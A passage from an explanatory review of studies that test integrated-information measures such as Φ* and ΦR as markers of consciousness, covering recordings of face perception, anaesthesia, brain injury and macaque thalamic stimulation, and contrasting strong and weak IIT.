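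They then checked whether trials on which a patient saw the same kind of thing had similar patterns. They did not fit any weights to improve the match, because they wanted to test whether the patterns themselves were similar. Across 22 combinations of patient, task and electrode location, patterns of Φ* matched what the patients saw better than the other two kinds of pattern, which did not differ from each other in how well they matched. The effect of the type of pattern was clear (F = 15.3), though the differences between patients were larger (F = 47.8). At most electrode locations, no measure did better than chance, but where a measure did match well, it was usually Φ*. Φ* also did best when the faces had identical contrast and only their visibility varied, a comparison for which three patients had enough trials.

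The choice of channels favoured Φ* because, for each combination, Haun and colleagues selected the four where Φ* rose most after a picture appeared. When they instead selected channels by mutual information or entropy, Φ* still performed best, but with lower accuracy.

The comparison is useful because mutual information includes what each channel predicts about itself, and Φ* removes this. When Haun and colleagues used only the entropy and mutual information of single channels, the patterns hardly matched perception. Interactions between channels therefore reflected what these patients saw more than single channels did. Haun and colleagues also offer a less theoretical explanation, that each step in calculating Φ* removes noise. If so, Φ* may match perception better because it is a cleaner signal, not because experience is integrated.

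The study provides little evidence about whether the channels combined information or only passed it on. When calculated from exact probabilities, Φ* is 1 bit for both the copy and XOR circuits compared earlier. But Haun and colleagues assumed that the signals followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, so their estimate depends only on how strongly pairs of signals are correlated. Neither input of an XOR gate is correlated with the output, so this version of Φ* would be 0 for XOR, the standard example of joint computation, and positive for a slightly noisy copy. It can still detect a channel that adds up its inputs.

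### Brain scans under anaesthesia and after injury

In *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition*, Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2024) used functional MRI, which covers the whole brain but gives a slower and less direct signal. It tracks changes in blood oxygen, here with one image every two seconds. The scans came from 15 volunteers (16 according to the methods section) before, during and after propofol anaesthesia, and from 22 patients who were unresponsive or minimally conscious after severe brain injury.

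Luppi and colleagues calculated ΦR for every pair among 454 brain regions. ΦR is the whole-minus-sum score that Mediano and colleagues corrected by adding the shared information back once. Luppi and colleagues looked for pairs whose score changed in the same direction in three comparisons: patients versus healthy volunteers, anaesthesia versus the wakefulness before it, and anaesthesia versus the recovery after it. Requiring all three helps to exclude changes specific to the drug or the injury.

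ΦR between regions of the default mode network, which is active in memory and in thinking about oneself, fell in all three comparisons. It rose between some pairs of regions, mostly involving the lateral prefrontal cortex, but these rises depended on how Luppi and colleagues divided up the brain and set their statistical threshold. The falls in the medial prefrontal cortex and the precuneus, at the back of the midline, didn't depend on those choices. The uncorrected whole-minus-sum score showed rises common to all three comparisons, but no common falls.

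The 2024 paper also uses scans of 100 other people to identify a "synergistic workspace", the regions whose interactions with the rest of the brain rank higher for synergy than for redundancy. Its "gateways" gather information from many networks, and its "broadcasters" send copies back out. The connections that lost integrated information all ran between gateways. Luppi and colleagues see this as a way to reconcile IIT with global workspace theory.

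The synergy in this proposal can be positive even when regions don't interact. Luppi and colleagues calculate it as the information that two regions together give about their joint future, minus the information given by the better of the two. Suppose two regions never interact, and each holds its own independent bit from one moment to the next. Together they give 2 bits and each alone gives 1, so their synergy is 1 bit. A region can therefore rank high partly because it stores something different from other regions. ΦR does not have this problem and is 0 for the pair.

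### Waking macaques by stimulating the thalamus

In January 2026, Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues published a larger study, *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown*, which analysed functional MRI from 15 people, five macaques, four marmosets and 43 mice under various anaesthetics. ΦR, averaged over all pairs of regions, fell with every combination of species and drug except one light anaesthetic mixture in mice. It also fell under that mixture when they measured it between two groups of three regions instead of between two single regions. In people, ΦR rose again on recovery.

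In a separate set of macaque scans, researchers used electrodes to stimulate the thalamus while the animals were still receiving propofol. Stimulating the central thalamus woke the animals and raised ΦR, especially at the higher voltage. This is stronger evidence than anaesthesia alone, because the drug was present throughout and only the animals' state changed. Stimulating a control site in the thalamus did not wake them. It had no detectable effect on ΦR at the higher voltage, but raised it slightly at the lower voltage. ΦR can therefore rise without a visible return of arousal, though Luppi and colleagues suggest that the change may have been too small to affect behaviour.

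They also calculated three alternative measures from the same scans: the uncorrected whole-minus-sum score, causal density (which is based on transfer entropy) and net information flow (the difference between pure transfer in one direction and in the other). The table shows how each changed under anaesthesia.

| Measure | Humans | Macaques | Marmosets | Mice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ΦR | falls | falls | falls | falls with one of two anaesthetics |
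| Whole-minus-sum | no change | no change | rises | rises |
| Causal density | falls, but does not recover | no change | no change | rises |
| Net information flow | falls | falls | falls | falls |

Luppi and colleagues then used all four measures together to predict how awake each stimulated or unstimulated macaque was, on a scale from 0 to 11. The four measures explained 57% of the variation in these scores, and ΦR accounted for 51% of the explained part, or about 29% of the total. Net information flow came second, with less than half of ΦR's share. When they added ordinary correlation between regions as a fifth predictor, ΦR's share was 46% and correlation's was 15%. The 156 scans came from only a few animals, and only two received stimulation, so these percentages may not hold for macaques in general.

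### Synergy or transfer

ΦR includes both synergy and transfer, so its success as the best marker in this comparison isn't evidence for synergy over transfer. It adds up every type of information flow that begins or ends as synergy, plus pure transfer in each direction. Two binary units that only exchange their states would have a ΦR of 2 bits, the maximum for such a pair. The circuit in which one unit copies another and nothing returns has a ΦR of 1 bit. A fall in ΦR could therefore mean that regions combine less information, pass on less, or both.

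Net information flow comes closer to testing transfer alone, because its formula leaves out synergy. It fell under anaesthesia in all four species and rose again on awakening, so a measure of transfer also follows consciousness to some extent. However, net flow is the difference between what two regions send each other rather than the total, so it is zero whenever they send equal amounts.

All these scan analyses use the minimum rule for redundancy, which causes a further difficulty. Luppi and colleagues note that under this rule, by definition, one of the two sources never has any unique information about the target. The same rule gave uninterpretable results for the copying pair, where both units should have had unique information. ΦR depends on the rule only through its term for shared information, so it is safer to use than any separate figure for synergy or transfer. A study that directly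 compared synergy with transfer would need a different rule, such as the geometric one from Liardi and colleagues.

We can also infer from the table that anaesthesia reduces redundancy, the shared information that separates ΦR from the whole-minus-sum score. If ΦR falls while the whole-minus-sum score stays the same, redundancy must have fallen by the same amount as ΦR. If the whole-minus-sum score rises, as in marmosets, redundancy must have fallen by more than ΦR did. Anaesthesia therefore weakens at least two ways in which the present state of a pair of regions predicts the next, rather than removing only integration.

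Synergy can also fall in people who are awake. *Synergistic and redundant information dynamics are modulated by Alzheimer's disease* (2026) compares brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease and people with normal cognition. In the patients, synergy was lower in all regions and redundancy was higher in most. Differences in cognitive ability explained the results about as well as the diagnosis did. Low synergy may therefore reflect poor cognitive function, which anaesthesia and severe brain injury also cause. A study of anaesthesia can't show whether low synergy reflects the loss of cognition or of consciousness, because the two disappear together.

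### From recorded signals to the theory

Even a perfect correlation between one of these measures and consciousness would be indirect evidence for IIT, because the theory's quantities depend on what a system would do if someone intervened on it. Leung and colleagues illustrate the problem with two flies that receive identical stimulation. Activity in one fly then predicts activity in the other, so a calculation from recordings alone might treat the two as a single integrated system. An experimenter who stimulated only one fly would find that they were separate.

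This affects one of Leung and colleagues' conclusions. They take the positive values of Φ throughout the fly brain as evidence of feedback, since a purely feedforward system has a Φ of 0. But an unrecorded group of neurons that drives two channels could make each channel's activity predict the other's, even if no signal passes between them. Anatomists have found feedback connections in the fly's visual system, so the conclusion may well be right, but the recordings can't establish it.

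Recordings can also miss integration that IIT counts. The inactive XOR grid has a high score on the 2008 measure, but its signals never change, so Φ*, ΦR and ordinary mutual information would all be 0. If an inactive brain area contributed to experience, as IIT allows, none of the measures computed from recorded signals would detect its contribution.

None of these studies searched for a complex or for the level of detail with the highest integrated information. Each electrode on the human cortex sums the activity of tens of thousands of neurons, and Haun and colleagues point out that the relevant units may be far smaller. A group of four channels would probably lie inside a larger complex or cut across several. In either case, under IIT, the group's Φ would not be the amount of anybody's consciousness.

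The practical measures can rank wirings differently from the current theory. In a computer model of the human brain, Luppi and colleagues kept the number and strength of connections the same and changed only their arrangement. ΦR was lowest when the arrangement was random or a lattice, and highest when it matched a real human brain. But under IIT 4.0, the six-unit lattice had a far higher Φ than the copying ring. The two lattices are very different systems, but a high ΦR can't stand in for a high Φ. ΦR is based on the 2008 measure, and the fly study used IIT 3.0, so none of these results tests IIT 4.0 or the 2025 revision.

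The studies of anaesthesia compare the measures with behaviour, since nobody can observe consciousness directly. Luppi and colleagues cite reports of dreaming in up to 27% of cases of anaesthesia, and of unresponsive people who could still imagine things on request, so some of the scans labelled unconscious may have come from people who were having experiences. It is uncertain whether flies are conscious at all. The study of visible and invisible faces has an advantage because the patients could say what they saw.

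### Integrated information as a marker

Most of these limits matter less if one gives up the claim that integrated information is consciousness. Barrett and colleagues call this approach weak IIT. Researchers who take it still hold that consciousness in brains goes with a combination of variety and unity, and they look for measurable quantities that capture both. A quantity succeeds if it distinguishes conscious from unconscious states, or one experience from another, and helps explain the difference. It doesn't have to equal the amount of experience, and its value for a photodiode or a grid of logic gates has no special meaning.

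Luppi and colleagues take this approach, though they don't use the name. In 2024 they treated integrated information as "a marker of consciousness" without assuming that the two are identical, and compared its role to that of general measures of signal complexity. In 2026 they said they did not intend to test any version of IIT. Haun and colleagues go further by suggesting that patterns of integrated information have the same structure as the experiences they accompany, but they describe their procedure as too indirect to test IIT.

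Markers of consciousness have to meet practical standards that aren't part of the theory. A person with a sudden brain injury usually has no earlier recording for comparison, so a marker must work across individuals. In flies, the detailed structure lost its advantage over Φ when it was tested across individuals. A marker can also use interventions that put the brain into only a small fraction of its possible states. The Perturbational Complexity Index measures the complexity of the brain's electrical response to a brief magnetic pulse, and Luppi and colleagues count it among the indices that best distinguish states of consciousness.

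Under weak IIT, experiments must also determine whether synergy, transfer or a mixture of the two is the best marker, and the answer may depend on the species and the type of recording. The mechanism behind a marker may be ordinary. Luppi and colleagues found that cortical regions lost more integrated information under anaesthesia if *PVALB*, a gene typical of certain inhibitory neurons, was more active there. The rank correlation was −0.40 in people and −0.61 in macaques. When they strengthened inhibition in the same pattern in their computer models, ΦR fell. Anaesthetics might therefore lower ΦR by increasing inhibition, whether consciousness is integrated information, global broadcasting or something else that inhibition disrupts.

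A marker found in this way applies to systems like those researchers tested it on. It can't show whether an unfolded brain would be conscious, and it gives no reason to call a large parity ring conscious. Conclusions about such systems require strong IIT, and a measure that works well in hospitals could be just as useful if strong IIT were false.
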